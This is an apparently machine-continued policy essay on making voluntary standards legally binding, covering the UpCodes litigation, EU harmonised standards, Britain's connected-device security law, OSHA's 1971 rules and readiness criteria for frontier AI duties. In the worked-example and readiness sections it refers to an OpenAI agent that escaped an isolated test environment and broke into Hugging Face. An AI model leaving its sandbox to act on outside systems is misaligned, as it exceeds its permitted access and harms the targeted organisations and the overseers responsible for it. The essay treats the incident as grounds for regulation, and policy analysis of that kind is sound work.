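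The judges thought UpCodes would probably win. LawNext's *Third Circuit Rules That UpCodes Publication of Incorporated Building Standards Is Likely* (2026) explains that ASTM publishes standards to tell industry about current best practice, whereas UpCodes publishes only the editions that are in the law, to tell people what the law is. Copying the whole text was reasonable because people need all of it to comply. The judges were less sure about the damage to ASTM, which funds its work by selling standards. They had no figures for how much of its income comes from standards that are in the law.

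The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* objects that the court confused UpCodes' stated mission with what it does, which is to reproduce the standards almost exactly. The legal argument could go either way at trial. Free access still seems right to me in principle, because people shouldn't have to pay to find out what the law requires of them, though someone has to fund the drafting.

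 Standards bodies that lose sales might depend more on fees from their industry members, which would make the next problem worse.

### Does industry end up writing the law?

Under the EU's approach since 1985, laws contain only essential requirements, and private organisations of experts and business representatives define the technical details, as the case note *The harmonized standards before the ECJ* describes. Critics object that the details often determine how safe a product is, and that nobody elected the people who write them. Committee work also takes a lot of staff time, which large companies can spare more easily than consumer groups.

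On 3 December 2026, three groups representing small firms and builders called for the EU's proposed standardisation regulation to give small companies a stronger role, in Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). The environmental group ECOS complained in *The use of standards in legislation and policies* (2018) that standards had acquired clear legal effects while the system for writing them had barely changed. The European Parliament had asked for more control and accountability in July 2017, according to van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin's *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction* (2017).

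The objection is stronger for AI safety than for crushed stone. A committee can decide on technical grounds how to measure sulphur, but a committee writing a standard for frontier AI might also have to decide how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable. That is a political question, and many of the relevant experts work for the companies the standard would bind.

Defenders of the system reply that public authorities decide what the committees work on. In the James Elliott case, the Commission's request listed the products and characteristics to cover, and CEN had to submit its work programme, progress reports and final drafts. This reply is convincing when the request is precise, but if the Commission merely asks for "appropriate" risk management, the committee has to make the political choices itself. The consumer organisation ANEC argues that standards should follow political decisions,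 and therefore wants clearer requests.

Officials also review the finished text before it gains legal effect. An American agency takes public comments and has to adopt each edition, while the Commission can refuse to cite a European standard. The quality of the review depends on the reviewers, and ANEC wants the Commission to replace the outside consultants who now assess standards with a permanent internal team that has a mix of expertise. Free access to standards helps outsiders spot weak ones, but it doesn't give them a vote on the committee.

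The last safeguard is a reserve power to bypass the standards bodies. Some EU laws let the Commission write its own "common specifications", which create the same presumption of conformity. The threat of using them may encourage a committee to finish on time. But Kommerskollegium, Sweden's trade board, warns in its policy brief *Common Specifications* that extending these powers before the wider reform could cause fragmentation and uncertainty, and that copyright questions remain unresolved. Common specifications also move the drafting from industry to officials, who may know less about the technology.

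These safeguards address much of the objection if legislators set the acceptable level of risk and committees decide only how to measure it, but much less if committees decide both.

### Comparing the routes

The ratings below are rough judgements. They assume that a usable voluntary text already exists, except for harmonised standards, where drafting the text is part of the route. The routes that make a rule easiest to update generally also make it easiest for a new government, or the company itself, to weaken.

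| Route | Speed | Certainty | Ease of revision | Democratic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying into an act | Slow | High | Low: needs an amending act | Strong: legislators approve the text |
| Reference to a fixed edition | Medium | High, but the edition may be outdated | Medium: officials or legislators adopt each edition | Medium |
| Reference to later editions | Fast after the first adoption | Lower, because the duty can change | High: automatic | Weak, unless an agency can block changes |
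| Presumption of conformity | Slow: six years on average in the EU | High for market access, limited in contract disputes | Low to medium: needs a new citation | Medium: depends on the request and review |
| Standards set by an agency | Medium | High once any lawsuits end | Medium: needs consultation and reasons | Indirect, through the act and the courts |
| General duty with an approved code | Medium to fast | Medium: other methods are open to dispute | High: regulator and minister can act | Indirect, through the minister |
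| Duty to follow a published policy | Fast | Depends on how precise the policy is | Very high: the company rewrites it | Weak over the policy's contents |
| Contract or licence conditions | Fast for contracts, slow for a new licensing system | High for those covered | High for new contracts, lower for licences | Mostly through the executive |

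## How is the wording of a standard turned into a legal duty?

Whichever route legislators choose, the law needs to set out a duty that a regulator can enforce. Committees that write voluntary standards can leave a lot open because companies can interpret unclear wording sensibly and carry on, but a company facing a fine has good reason to read the same wording as narrowly as possible.

### A worked example

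Suppose a voluntary code contains the sentence "Developers should isolate the environments in which they test powerful models." This is good advice, but it would be hard to prove that anyone had ignored it, since each company can decide for itself what counts as isolated and which models are powerful. A drafter might turn it into something like this:

> 1. A developer must keep any environment where it tests a covered model separate from outside systems, so that the model cannot act on those systems without the developer's permission.
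> 2. A developer is anyone who trains a model or pays someone else to train it. A covered model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.
> 3. A developer that follows a method approved by the regulator counts as complying with paragraph 1, unless it had reason to know that the method was failing.
> 4. Before testing starts, someone who did not build the environment must check the separation. The developer must keep a record of the check for five years and show it to the regulator on request.
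> 5. The regulator may permit a test that needs a connection to an outside system.
> 6. The regulator may inspect an environment, order a developer to stop testing, and fine it up to 4% of worldwide turnover. The developer may appeal to a court.
> 7. These duties start 12 months after the act passes, and cover tests already under way on that date.
> 8. Ministers may change the figure in paragraph 2 by regulations, if the legislature approves.

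Changing "should" to "must" does little by itself. In technical standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, but both bind only people who have chosen to follow the standard. ETSI doesn't allow "must" in its standards except in quotations, according to a note in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). "Must" has force in the example because paragraph 6 gives someone the power to act on a breach. A drafter also can't safely change every "should", since a committee may have agreed to a recommendation only because nobody had to follow it. American workplace regulators ran into trouble with such wording after adopting voluntary standards in bulk in 1971.

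Paragraph 2 defines who has to comply and for which models. It uses the computing threshold from California's SB 53, so a developer knows before training a model whether the law applies. However, the threshold excludes dangerous models trained with less computing power. A drafter could instead cover models with "dangerous capabilities", which is closer to the real concern, but a developer would then have to test a model to find out whether the testing rules applied to it. The definition of a developer also excludes firms that only test other companies' models. Covering everyone who runs tests would close that gap, but it would also regulate universities and perhaps the government's own AI institute.

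The hardest choice is between stating an outcome and prescribing a method. Paragraph 1 states the outcome that the model can't act on outside systems. Developers can meet it however they like, and it won't go out of date when methods improve. But a regulator may struggle to prove a breach until a model has acted on an outside system, and a developer that took every sensible precaution would still be liable. Requiring only "reasonable steps" would be fairer to careful companies, but the regulator would then have to argue about what is reasonable with people who know far more about the system than it does.

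If the law instead prescribed a method, such as testing only on machines without an internet connection, an inspector could check it quickly. But a developer could obey the rule and a model could still escape by a route the drafter hadn't thought of. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face came out of an isolated test environment, so a rule that only required isolation might not have covered that case. Paragraph 3 therefore keeps the outcome as the duty and makes approved methods one way to meet it, much as Britain's workplace safety codes do. This depends on the regulator being able to keep its list of methods up to date.

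The record in paragraph 4 lets an inspector find a problem before an accident. It also describes the weak points of a company's security, so the regulator would have to protect it. Paragraph 5 includes an exemption because some useful tests need a connection. Without the exemption, developers would have to skip those tests or break the law. The regulator must have someone who can judge requests for permission, or they will be either delayed or approved without proper scrutiny.

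A fine matters less to a rich company than an order to stop testing, though a badly judged order could delay safety work. The one-year delay in paragraph 7 gives developers time to build what they need, and they can't avoid the duty by starting tests early because it also covers tests already under way. Paragraph 8 lets ministers keep the threshold up to date without a new act. They can't change the duty itself, but a new government could make it apply to far fewer models by raising the threshold, if legislators approved.

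### Britain's rules for connected devices

Britain went from a voluntary code to legal duties for consumer "internet of things" (IoT) products, such as smart speakers, security cameras and baby monitors. Many came with the same factory password on every unit, such as "admin". In October 2016 attackers used malware called Mirai to take over large numbers of badly protected devices and flood other computers with traffic.

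Ministers at first hoped to avoid legislation. In March 2018 the UK government's *Secure by Design Report* expressed a preference "for the market to solve this problem", with further action if it didn't do so quickly. That October the government published its *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security*, which contained 13 guidelines. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in February 2019 and a full European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. Many manufacturers still ignored the advice, and a minister later told Parliament that poor security practices were commonplace despite the code and the standards.

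The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, which became law in December 2022, contains the general duties, enforcement powers and penalties. Ministers put the security requirements in secondary legislation, the *Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products* regulations (2023), which came into force with the rest of the regime on 29 April 2024. Only parts of three of the 13 guidelines became compulsory.

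| Subject | Guideline in the 2018 code | Legal duty since April 2024 | Still voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Unique, with no universal factory default | Unique to each product or chosen by the user, and not easily guessable | Wider good practice on checking who a user is |
| Reports of security flaws | Provide a public contact and act on reports in a timely manner | Publish a contact, and say when people will get an acknowledgement and progress updates | Fixing the flaw promptly |
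| Software updates | Provide timely, secure updates and publish a minimum support period, with reasons | Publish the minimum support period and don't shorten it | Making a product updatable, and issuing updates promptly |

The password rule shows how much a drafter may have to add. The guideline is one sentence, but in the regulations it becomes a list of forbidden kinds of password (for example, "password1" on one unit and "password2" on the next), three exceptions and eight definitions. To cover bad methods they couldn't list, the drafters banned passwords that are guessable in a way "unacceptable as part of good industry practice", and defined that practice by what a skilled and experienced cryptographer would do.

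Schedule 2 of the regulations also lets a manufacturer comply by following named provisions of EN 303 645 or, for reports of security flaws, parts of an ISO/IEC standard. A company that already follows the international standard therefore doesn't need a separate British process.

The update rule was weakened the most when it became law, because a company can comply by publishing a date. In *Smart Device Security Rules Feedback*, Thomas objected to similar Australian rules, arguing that a manufacturer could design a product that can't receive updates. The British duty has the same gap because it applies only to hardware and software that can receive updates.

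### Why only three requirements?

Officials had put these three guidelines first in the 2018 code because they expected them to bring the largest security benefits in the short term. The three were also fairly clear. *Best Practices for IoT Security* (2020), an academic analysis of all 13 guidelines, found the password guideline relatively intuitive and several others rather vague. Two of the three legal duties require publishing information, which a regulator can check on a website without taking a product apart.

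The evidence that voluntary action had failed was strongest for the reporting of security flaws. In 2018, over 90% of 331 manufacturers supplying the UK lacked a vulnerability disclosure programme that met the government's expected standard, according to the *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things* (2020) from DCMS, the department then responsible for digital policy. A survey of 6,482 consumers also suggested that many weren't demanding better security because they assumed they already had it. Of those who didn't rank security among their top four considerations when buying a device, 72% said they expected it to be built in.

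The department consulted in May and June 2019 and received 60 written responses. Many of those who answered the question supported the three requirements as a minimum. Several wanted more of the 13 guidelines, or all of them, to be compulsory, and one warned of a "race to the bottom" in which companies did only what was compulsory. The government replied that some guidelines don't suit every device and that it would add requirements in stages. It had preferred a compulsory security label, but respondents disagreed about labels, partly because a printed label can't be updated when new flaws are discovered. The eventual law required the security measures instead of a label.

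A second consultation in 2020 drew 110 responses and changed the scope. The UK government's *Government response to the call for views* (2021) shows that more respondents wanted laptops covered than not, but the government left them out at first while keeping smartphones in. Laptops are more likely than smartphones to be sold to a customer's specification, and sellers sometimes reconfigure them, which makes it harder to establish whether the finished product meets the minimum requirements. Officials also acknowledged that respondents might not represent businesses or the public as a whole.

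### Enforcement and corrections

The Office for Product Safety and Standards, an existing regulator, enforces the rules. The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus up to £20,000 a day for a continuing breach, according to *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study commissioned by the science and technology department (DSIT). The regulator can also stop sales or order a recall, and a company that ignores its notices commits an offence. Manufacturers must keep records of compliance failures for ten years.

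Manufacturers declare compliance in a statement that must "accompany" the product. InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act* explains that no outside body has to test the product first. The act doesn't define "accompany" or "document", and companies weren't sure what form the statement should take. In its guidance, *The UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Product Security) regime*, the government accepted that the statement could be digital but left each business to work out how to make it accompany the product.

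The start date caused a more expensive problem because the duties cover any product "made available" after April 2024, including stock already in warehouses. Manufacturers told DSIT's researchers that they might have to scrap goods they couldn't make compliant. Limiting the rule to products first placed on the market after that date would have avoided this, but it could have let shops keep selling insecure devices for years.

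Ministers also intended to exempt cars, but the exemption wasn't ready in time, so for a while the regulator had to promise to be pragmatic about vehicles the law still covered. The amendment that exempted them also inserted a missing word, "period", into the rule on updates, according to the copy on the legal database vLex. Such mistakes do little harm in a voluntary code because its publisher can correct them the same day.

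### Five prime ministers

Theresa May's government published the code and opened the first consultation. Boris Johnson's government decided to legislate and introduced the bill in November 2021. The bill was still before Parliament during Liz Truss's seven weeks in office and became law under Rishi Sunak, whose government also made the regulations and brought them into force. Keir Starmer's Labour government took office in July 2024, kept the regime and amended it in 2025. One amendment lets manufacturers rely on certain Japanese and Singaporean security labels, according to a Lords debate published by Westminster Brief.

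This is a good record of continuity, but four of the five prime ministers came from the same party, and the law was already in force when the other party took office. The policy also had fairly broad industry support. The same digital minister, Matt Warman, signed the government's responses to both consultations, and ETSI's standard gave officials a fixed text to work from whoever was in office.

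### Have manufacturers complied?

DSIT's researchers interviewed 33 manufacturers between January and March 2024, just before the rules took effect, so their findings are a baseline for judging the law. About half of the manufacturers had met the password and reporting requirements for all their products (52% and 58%), but only 27% had met the one on support periods. These figures may well be too high, since the researchers had approached nearly 400 companies and some refused for fear of revealing that they didn't comply.

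Days after the rules came into force, the testing firm SafeShark reported that 92 of the 124 products it had checked failed, according to Advanced Television's *Huge non-compliant rates in connected devices* (2024). Only about a quarter of the product websites gave a support date. SafeShark has a commercial interest in demand for testing, and such an early check is weak evidence of how companies behaved later.

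The best later evidence comes from *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025*, by Panesar, Neve and colleagues at Copper Horse (2026). The company has checked every year since 2018 whether makers of popular devices around the world give security researchers a way to report flaws. The share that do rose from 9.7% in 2018 to 24% in 2023, then to 35.6% in 2024, the year the British rules started, and 40.5% of 491 manufacturers in 2025. The 2024 rise was the largest in the series, and some companies' new policies name the British act, so the law probably had an effect, though other countries were preparing similar rules that may also have contributed.

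The British rules require a timescale as well as a contact, and only 27.7% of the manufacturers sampled provided both in 2025, up from about 21% a year earlier. Many of them may not sell in Britain, so this isn't a British compliance rate. Panesar and colleagues also looked at up to 15 popular manufacturers stocked by each of 15 retailers. At three British retailers, all of these manufacturers had a disclosure policy. Compliance therefore seems much better among well-known brands in British shops than in the world market, where only 16 of the 68 manufacturers new to the 2025 sample had a policy. These figures don't show whether passwords have improved, which can't be checked from a company's website alone.

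### The UK code on AI cyber security

Britain has begun the same process for AI. In January 2025 the government published a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI, and ETSI issued a technical specification based on it in April. In December ETSI adopted a revised version as a full European standard, EN 304 223. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard also draws on earlier guidelines from British and American cyber security agencies. ETSI took eight months to turn the specification into a full standard, half the time it had taken for connected devices.

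The code and the standard both set out 13 principles, covering a system from design to disposal. The standard still refers to what "the voluntary Code" expects of developers, apparently left over from the British text. The two differ mainly in status. The code is one government's advice, whereas national standards bodies across Europe had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards.

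That deadline applied to standards bodies, not to AI companies, and neither text appears to have become binding on developers. EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists no directive or regulation connected with the standard in its catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

One provision of the standard resembles the sentence in the worked example. Under it, developers "shall" create dedicated environments for developing and tuning models, with technical controls to keep them separate. A drafter would still need to make most of the same additions. ETSI defines a developer as anyone who creates or adapts an AI model or system, with no threshold for size or capability. The provision also doesn't explain how much separation is enough, though ETSI's companion document on assessing conformity may help with that. The provision's stated purpose is mainly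 to keep non-public training data from spreading to other systems, so a legislature that copied it to stop powerful models from escaping would have a duty written for a different problem.

The legal duties for connected devices began nearly four years after the European standard. If ministers took as long over AI, duties based on EN 304 223 would begin in late 2029, after the deadline for Britain's next general election.

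## What makes a standard ready to be made mandatory?

There is no agreed official list of tests that a standard must pass before a legislature makes it compulsory. Officials have still had to decide, and some have written down what they look for. Their texts, and an American case from 1971 in which officials barely checked whether a standard was ready, provide enough material for a set of readiness criteria.

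### Where the criteria come from

The UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) sets conditions for imposing legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Ministers would consider legislating only if existing protections were no longer adequate, they concluded that existing legal powers couldn't deal with the risks, and they doubted that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively. They would also need to have identified targeted measures to reduce the risks, and be confident that binding rules would significantly reduce risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

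Most of these conditions concern whether the country needs a law. They help less in judging a particular standard, because ministers didn't explain what evidence would make them confident.

American regulators have more practical guidance. Before an agency puts a private standard into a regulation, the Office of Management and Budget wants it to consider how much protection the standard gives, what it costs, how widely companies already use it and whether small firms could comply. The agency should also ask whether it can enforce the standard, whether the wording has too much or too little detail, how the standards body maintains the text, and how the technology has changed since the last revision. Agencies weigh these factors case by case, so a standard can do badly on one and still become law.

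The same guidance lets agencies examine measurement methods less closely than standards that depend on more subjective factors. In AI, a standard for counting the computing operations used in training would presumably need less scrutiny than one that sets an acceptable level of risk.

Before the European Commission cites a harmonised standard, it checks the standard more narrowly, against its own request, because legislators have already decided what the law requires. A clear and popular standard can still fail if it deals with the wrong risk, such as losses to companies when the law is about protecting the public.

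### The American workplace rules of 1971

In 1970 Congress passed a workplace safety act for the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to enforce. Industry had argued that federal standards were unnecessary because businesses already followed voluntary ones, according to EHS Today's *Seven Decades of Safety*. Congress responded by having the government make those voluntary standards mandatory.

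Normally the Labor Department, which includes OSHA, had to propose each rule, take comments and hold a hearing if anyone objected. For the act's first two years, the department could skip these steps for any "national consensus standard", meaning one that a recognised standards body had published after the people affected had substantially agreed to it. It had to adopt each of these standards as soon as practicable, unless it decided that the standard wouldn't improve safety or health.

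The act took effect on 28 April 1971. OSHA published its rules a month later, and they came into force that August. The law would have allowed a two-year phase-in, according to the Department of Labor's *George Guenther Administration, 1971-1973*.

Harter's 1977 article *In Search of OSHA* blamed hasty editing for some of the problems that arose when OSHA made voluntary standards mandatory. OSHA's editors often cut the words that limited a standard to particular circumstances. One voluntary standard told workers who cut ice on ponds not to put that ice in their drinks, because it was likely to be contaminated. OSHA's version banned ice in drinking water at every workplace. The rules on ladders ran to 22 pages and gave the Latin names of acceptable woods, because the original text was a specification for ladder manufacturers.

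The gaps were probably more dangerous than the silly rules. Detailed machine-guarding standards covered only seven types of machine, which safety engineers thought were at most 15% of the types in general use. Congress had known that the standards were poor. A Senate report said that a large proportion of the voluntary standards were seriously out of date and that many represented "merely the lowest common denominator" among interested groups. Companies could previously ignore an obsolete standard, but now they could be fined for doing so.

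Small businesses rebelled against OSHA, and in 1972 members of Congress introduced more than 80 bills to limit its powers. Congress twice passed an exemption for small employers. It failed only because President Nixon, in a budget dispute, vetoed the spending bills that contained it.

The agency also lost a court case over changing "should" to "shall". In November 1974 a worker at a copper smelter in Utah fell from a makeshift scaffold that was nearly 12 feet up and had no guardrails. The original voluntary standard said that platforms above 10 feet "should" have guardrails, and OSHA's version said they "shall". In *Usery v. Kennecott Copper Corporation* (1977), the Tenth Circuit held that this change made the rule unenforceable. The shortcut covered only what the standard's writers had agreed to, which was a recommendation.

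Restoring the voluntary standard's original wording didn't make the rule enforceable either. OSHA's first version of a rule on older cranes said that owners "shall" modify them, but ten weeks later the agency went back to the standard's "should". It still treated the rule as compulsory and cited two steel companies for not complying. In *Marshall v. Pittsburgh-Des Moines Steel Company* (1978), the Third Circuit accepted that OSHA had meant the rule to be binding, but held that the shortcut did not let the agency make an advisory rule mandatory. OSHA could have done that through the ordinary procedure.

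The unenforceable rules also sometimes kept OSHA from using the act's general duty, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. The commission that hears appeals against OSHA's citations decided that the agency couldn't use this duty for a hazard that a "should" rule already covered, so workers had less legal protection with the rule than without it.

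OSHA spent years undoing the damage. In 1977 its new head, Eula Bingham, told inspectors to ignore breaches of rules that had nothing to do with safety or health, and staff began reviewing more than a thousand of the adopted standards, according to the Department of Labor's *Eula Bingham Administration, 1977-1981*. The former labor secretary Ray Marshall (1981) reported in *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)* that the agency removed 928 provisions in 1978, about a tenth of the total wording of its standards.

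In 1982 OSHA proposed to revoke another 194 provisions, nearly all of them advisory. It received 58 comments, 18 of them opposed, and 12 of those opponents wanted OSHA to write compulsory replacements first. OSHA's *Revocation of Advisory and Repetitive Standards* (1984) removed 153 of the provisions. The agency kept the other 41, which it still couldn't enforce, because employers relied on them for guidance or needed them to understand a compulsory rule.

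Speed was only one cause of the trouble. By 1977 the ordinary procedure had produced only a handful of new standards, so without the shortcut many hazards might have had no federal rule for years. But the act let officials reject any standard that wouldn't improve safety, and they used about a month of the two years it gave them to review the standards.

### Nine criteria

Before it is made mandatory, a standard needs a defined harm and some evidence that the practice it requires reduces that harm. The British ban on shared default passwords meets both conditions, since attackers were using such passwords to take over devices. OSHA's ban on ice didn't identify a harm, because the editors had removed the reference to the ponds that made the ice dangerous.

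The wording should lead two competent assessors to the same verdict. They would probably agree on whether a platform more than 10 feet up has a guardrail on each open side. But the smelter case also involved a less clear rule, that employers "shall" provide a ladder. OSHA took this to mean that employers had to make workers use the ladder, while the Tenth Circuit thought having one available was enough. Courts tend to read an unclear rule in the company's favour when breaking it carries a penalty, because people are entitled to fair warning of what the law requires.

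Measurement has to be repeatable, so that different testers get the same result, and valid, so that the result is relevant to safety. A limit on workplace noise can meet both requirements, because inspectors can read the same level on a meter and loud noise damages hearing. Another OSHA rule required a support one-eighth of an inch from a grinding wheel, whatever the size of the piece being ground. Anyone could measure the gap, and inspectors issued 6,400 citations for it in a single year. But Harter argued that a support that close could get in the way when grinding large pieces, without making the work safer.

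A test for frontier models could easily have the same flaw, since a score may be repeatable and still be a poor guide to what a model will do outside the test. In 2024 the UK Government doubted that available techniques could justify calling any AI system "safe", so a duty to pass a safety test would have failed this criterion then.

Before a practice becomes mandatory, several developers should already use it, at a known cost. OSHA's rules partly met this test for large companies, many of which had long-standing safety programmes and knew the voluntary standards, but not for small employers, who often first encountered the standards as law. Legislators should therefore ask which companies have tried a practice as well as how many, because a safeguard that three of the richest AI developers use may be unaffordable for a smaller one.

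There must also be enough competent people to check compliance, and they should be independent of the company. Almost anyone can check whether a manufacturer has published a support date for its product. But an OSHA inspector who found a saw cutting plastic, when the only detailed standard covered saws for wood, would have to judge on the spot whether a vaguer rule applied. Certification of methods for assessing AI also does not yet meet this condition, if British ministers were right in 2025 that the market was too immature.

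The regulator needs powers and staff. Britain gave its device rules to an existing product regulator that could stop sales and impose large fines. OSHA was responsible for five million workplaces but limited its hiring because it expected the states to do much of the enforcement. Fewer states took part than it had hoped. In the mid-1970s its average fine was around $600 for a serious violation and $25 for other violations, so a company had little reason to spend money on compliance before an inspector came. OSHA couldn't visit a company just to give advice, because it would have had to issue a citation for any violation it noticed.

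A standard's text must be public and reasonably stable. A dated edition of a published standard meets this test if people can get hold of it. A company's own safety framework is public, but it would be too unstable to serve as a common standard if the company could revise it three times in three months. Instability also discourages compliance. Some managers held off investing in compliance with OSHA's first rules because they expected the agency to replace them.

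A standard should fit with other countries' rules where possible, because duplicate testing wastes time. Britain, for example, accepts Japanese and Singaporean security labels for devices. A country would fail this criterion if it made developers repeat an equivalent foreign test in a slightly different format. A World Trade Organization agreement also requires governments to base technical rules for products on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. The agreement doesn't cover services, so it isn't clear how far it applies to a model that people use over the internet.

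Finally, the law needs a practical way to revise the standard. Under the American toy safety rules, a new edition takes effect automatically unless officials object. OSHA could adopt standards in bulk for two years, but then had to use the full procedure to change any of them. Most of the original rules were still in force in 1977, including many that were already outdated in 1970.

### Which criteria can wait until commencement

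A standard doesn't need to meet all nine criteria before a legislature votes on it. The legislature can leave a problem until later if a regulator will be able to fix it without an amending act.

Drafters therefore have to get the harm, the evidence, the meaning of the central duty and the regulator's powers right before the law passes. They also have to get the procedure for revision right, because without it officials can't correct anything else. The act should also allow officials to recognise foreign and international standards, even if they choose which ones later.

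Other criteria need not be met until commencement, the date on which the duty starts to apply. Between the law's passage and that date, officials can settle the method of measurement, publish the final technical text, find out what compliance costs smaller firms, and train inspectors. Outside assessors may not exist until a law creates demand for them, so requiring them to be in place before the law passes could delay it indefinitely.

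If the law sets a fixed start date and the standards work isn't finished by then, companies may face a duty they don't know how to meet. The duty could instead start only when what companies need to comply is available, as the European Commission proposed in 2025 for some of the AI Act's requirements. But this gives standards committees, which have many industry members, some control over when the law takes effect. A final date by which the duty must start, even if the work is unfinished, would limit that control.

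### Principles first, rules later?

How ready a standard must be before it becomes mandatory depends on how specific the duty is. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares principles, such as a requirement that frontier AI systems be safe and secure, with rules, such as a requirement to test models for dangerous capabilities using a named protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier and less expensive to enforce, but they can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better to change and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which behaviour would best achieve its aim. Most duties fall between the two, and the right level of detail can vary between requirements.

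For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, plus perhaps a few detailed rules, and having regulators and third parties closely watch how developers comply. They also say that governments should urgently build up their regulators and that the law should probably become more rule-based over time.

This advice rests on seven assumptions. The risks are poorly understood and changing fast, many safety practices are new, and developers are best placed to improve those practices. Developers' incentives differ from the public interest. Regulators have limited expertise and information, but they can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Lastly, developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who disputes these assumptions might prefer more rules.

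The assumption about regulators' judgement seems the weakest to me. An agency that knows too little to write a good test may also be unable to recognise a bad one. Still, a regulator can make a company explain its choices and compare them with what other developers do, which is easier than inventing a test. But this takes skilled staff, and without them a principle lets each company decide for itself what "safe" means.

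OSHA's experience gives some support to both sides. Its general duty covered hazards that the detailed rules missed, but companies couldn't tell what the duty required and wanted assurance before they spent large sums. The agency could not give specific advice on site, and it had far too many workplaces to advise anyway. A frontier AI regulator would supervise only a few developers and could discuss a principle with each of them, if the law allowed it. Principles are therefore more workable for frontier AI than they were for American workplaces, at least while there are few developers.

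### The argument over waiting

The UK Government argued in 2024 that binding measures introduced too soon could fail to address the risks, go out of date or stifle innovation. It said every country would eventually need legislation, but only "once understanding of risk has matured". OSHA's early years are good evidence for this caution. Bad rules produced a backlash that nearly exempted small employers from the law altogether, and fixing the rules took more than a decade.

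Whittlestone, Shaffer Shane and Robinson replied within days in *The UK is heading in the right direction on AI regulation*, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Whittlestone was advising the responsible department one day a week at the time. All three broadly supported the government's approach but thought it too slow. They argued that information about AI will always be incomplete, so there will never be a perfect time to act. A law takes several years even if work starts at once, and meanwhile risks remain unaddressed, other countries may set the terms, and businesses don't know what to expect.

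They also complained that the government had defined its conditions so broadly that it had no clear target. They wanted more specific conditions, including a way to judge whether companies were keeping their voluntary commitments well enough, and a timetable for checking. The same criticism applies to the nine criteria, since a reluctant minister can interpret "enough evidence" and "competent assessors" however they like.

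Industry can also use readiness criteria to delay a law, because it controls much of the evidence. If several companies must already use a practice before it can become compulsory, a company can help block the requirement by not adopting the practice. Developers also know what safeguards cost and decide how much access outside assessors get. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The UK Government acknowledged that competition between developers was intense and that commercial incentives might not always match the public good.

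One answer is to start with duties that don't need a mature test. Whittlestone and colleagues wanted immediate legal requirements for companies to report training runs above a set size, give regular updates on how they assess risks, and give the UK's AI Safety Institute access to their models. Disclosure can supply the evidence that later, more specific rules need, such as data on costs and failures, so governments should not wait for that evidence before requiring disclosure.

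But disclosure doesn't stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, and the reports are of little use if the regulator has no staff to read them. Legislators might also treat a reporting law as proof that they have dealt with the problem.

A legislature can also impose a duty to achieve an outcome, like the one in the worked example on testing environments. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to prefer standards that state the required result and leave the method open, where feasible. Such a duty can become law before anyone agrees on the best method, and it gives developers a reason to look for one. However, a breach is hard to prove before any harm has happened. That may be acceptable for a leak or a minor intrusion, since the prospect of a fine encourages care and the developer can compensate the victims. It is much less acceptable for a catastrophe that could kill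 thousands of people, because a penalty afterwards can't repair the damage and the company may not survive to pay it.

For the most severe risks, legislators may have to require some specific precautions before there is good evidence for them. They can limit the harm from a mistake by choosing precautions that are easy to reverse, applying them only to the few largest developers, and letting the regulator approve alternatives that work at least as well. OSHA allowed similar alternatives. In September 1971, within weeks of its rules coming into force, it granted the aircraft maker Boeing the first interim variance, a temporary exemption for employers who can show that they protect workers equally well by other means.

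## Which frontier AI safety practices are ready now?

Legislatures could already require developers to report incidents, publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and let government testers examine their models. A practice counts as ready if a legislature could pass the duty today and leave a regulator to settle the remaining details before it takes effect. Parts of several other practices are also ready, but safety cases and numerical limits on risk are far from ready. These verdicts are the author's judgement, and someone else applying the same nine criteria could reasonably disagree with a few of them.

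### Reporting and disclosure

Incident reporting is ready. The break-in at Hugging Face made the harm clear, filing a report takes a developer little effort, and California already has a system for receiving reports. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of a reporting duty as one of ten critical gaps in the UK's AI safety framework.

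The definition of an incident still needs work. California's threshold excluded the Hugging Face break-in, and any definition based on deaths or property damage will exclude most early warnings. A better definition would cover every case in which a model enters an outside system without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. That would produce many more reports to triage. In their Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that how incident information is triaged is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

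Governments could also make publishing a safety framework compulsory now, and three American states have laws on frontier AI that build on the practice. But Stelling and colleagues gave the frameworks a median score of 18%, which suggests that there is no good common text to copy into law yet. Cotra, who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, thinks that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). A law can reasonably make a company publish a framework, follow it and explain any changes, but it can't yet specify in much detail what a good one contains.

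Whistleblower protection needs no new science. Employment law has long protected people who report other dangers, and a tribunal doesn't need to know how to measure AI risk to decide whether a company punished an employee. SB 53 already protects some employees of frontier developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists insufficient protection as another of Britain's ten gaps. There is little evidence so far of how well such laws work inside AI companies, but they place almost no burden on honest companies, and employees often know things that outside evaluators are not allowed to publish.

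### Access for government testers

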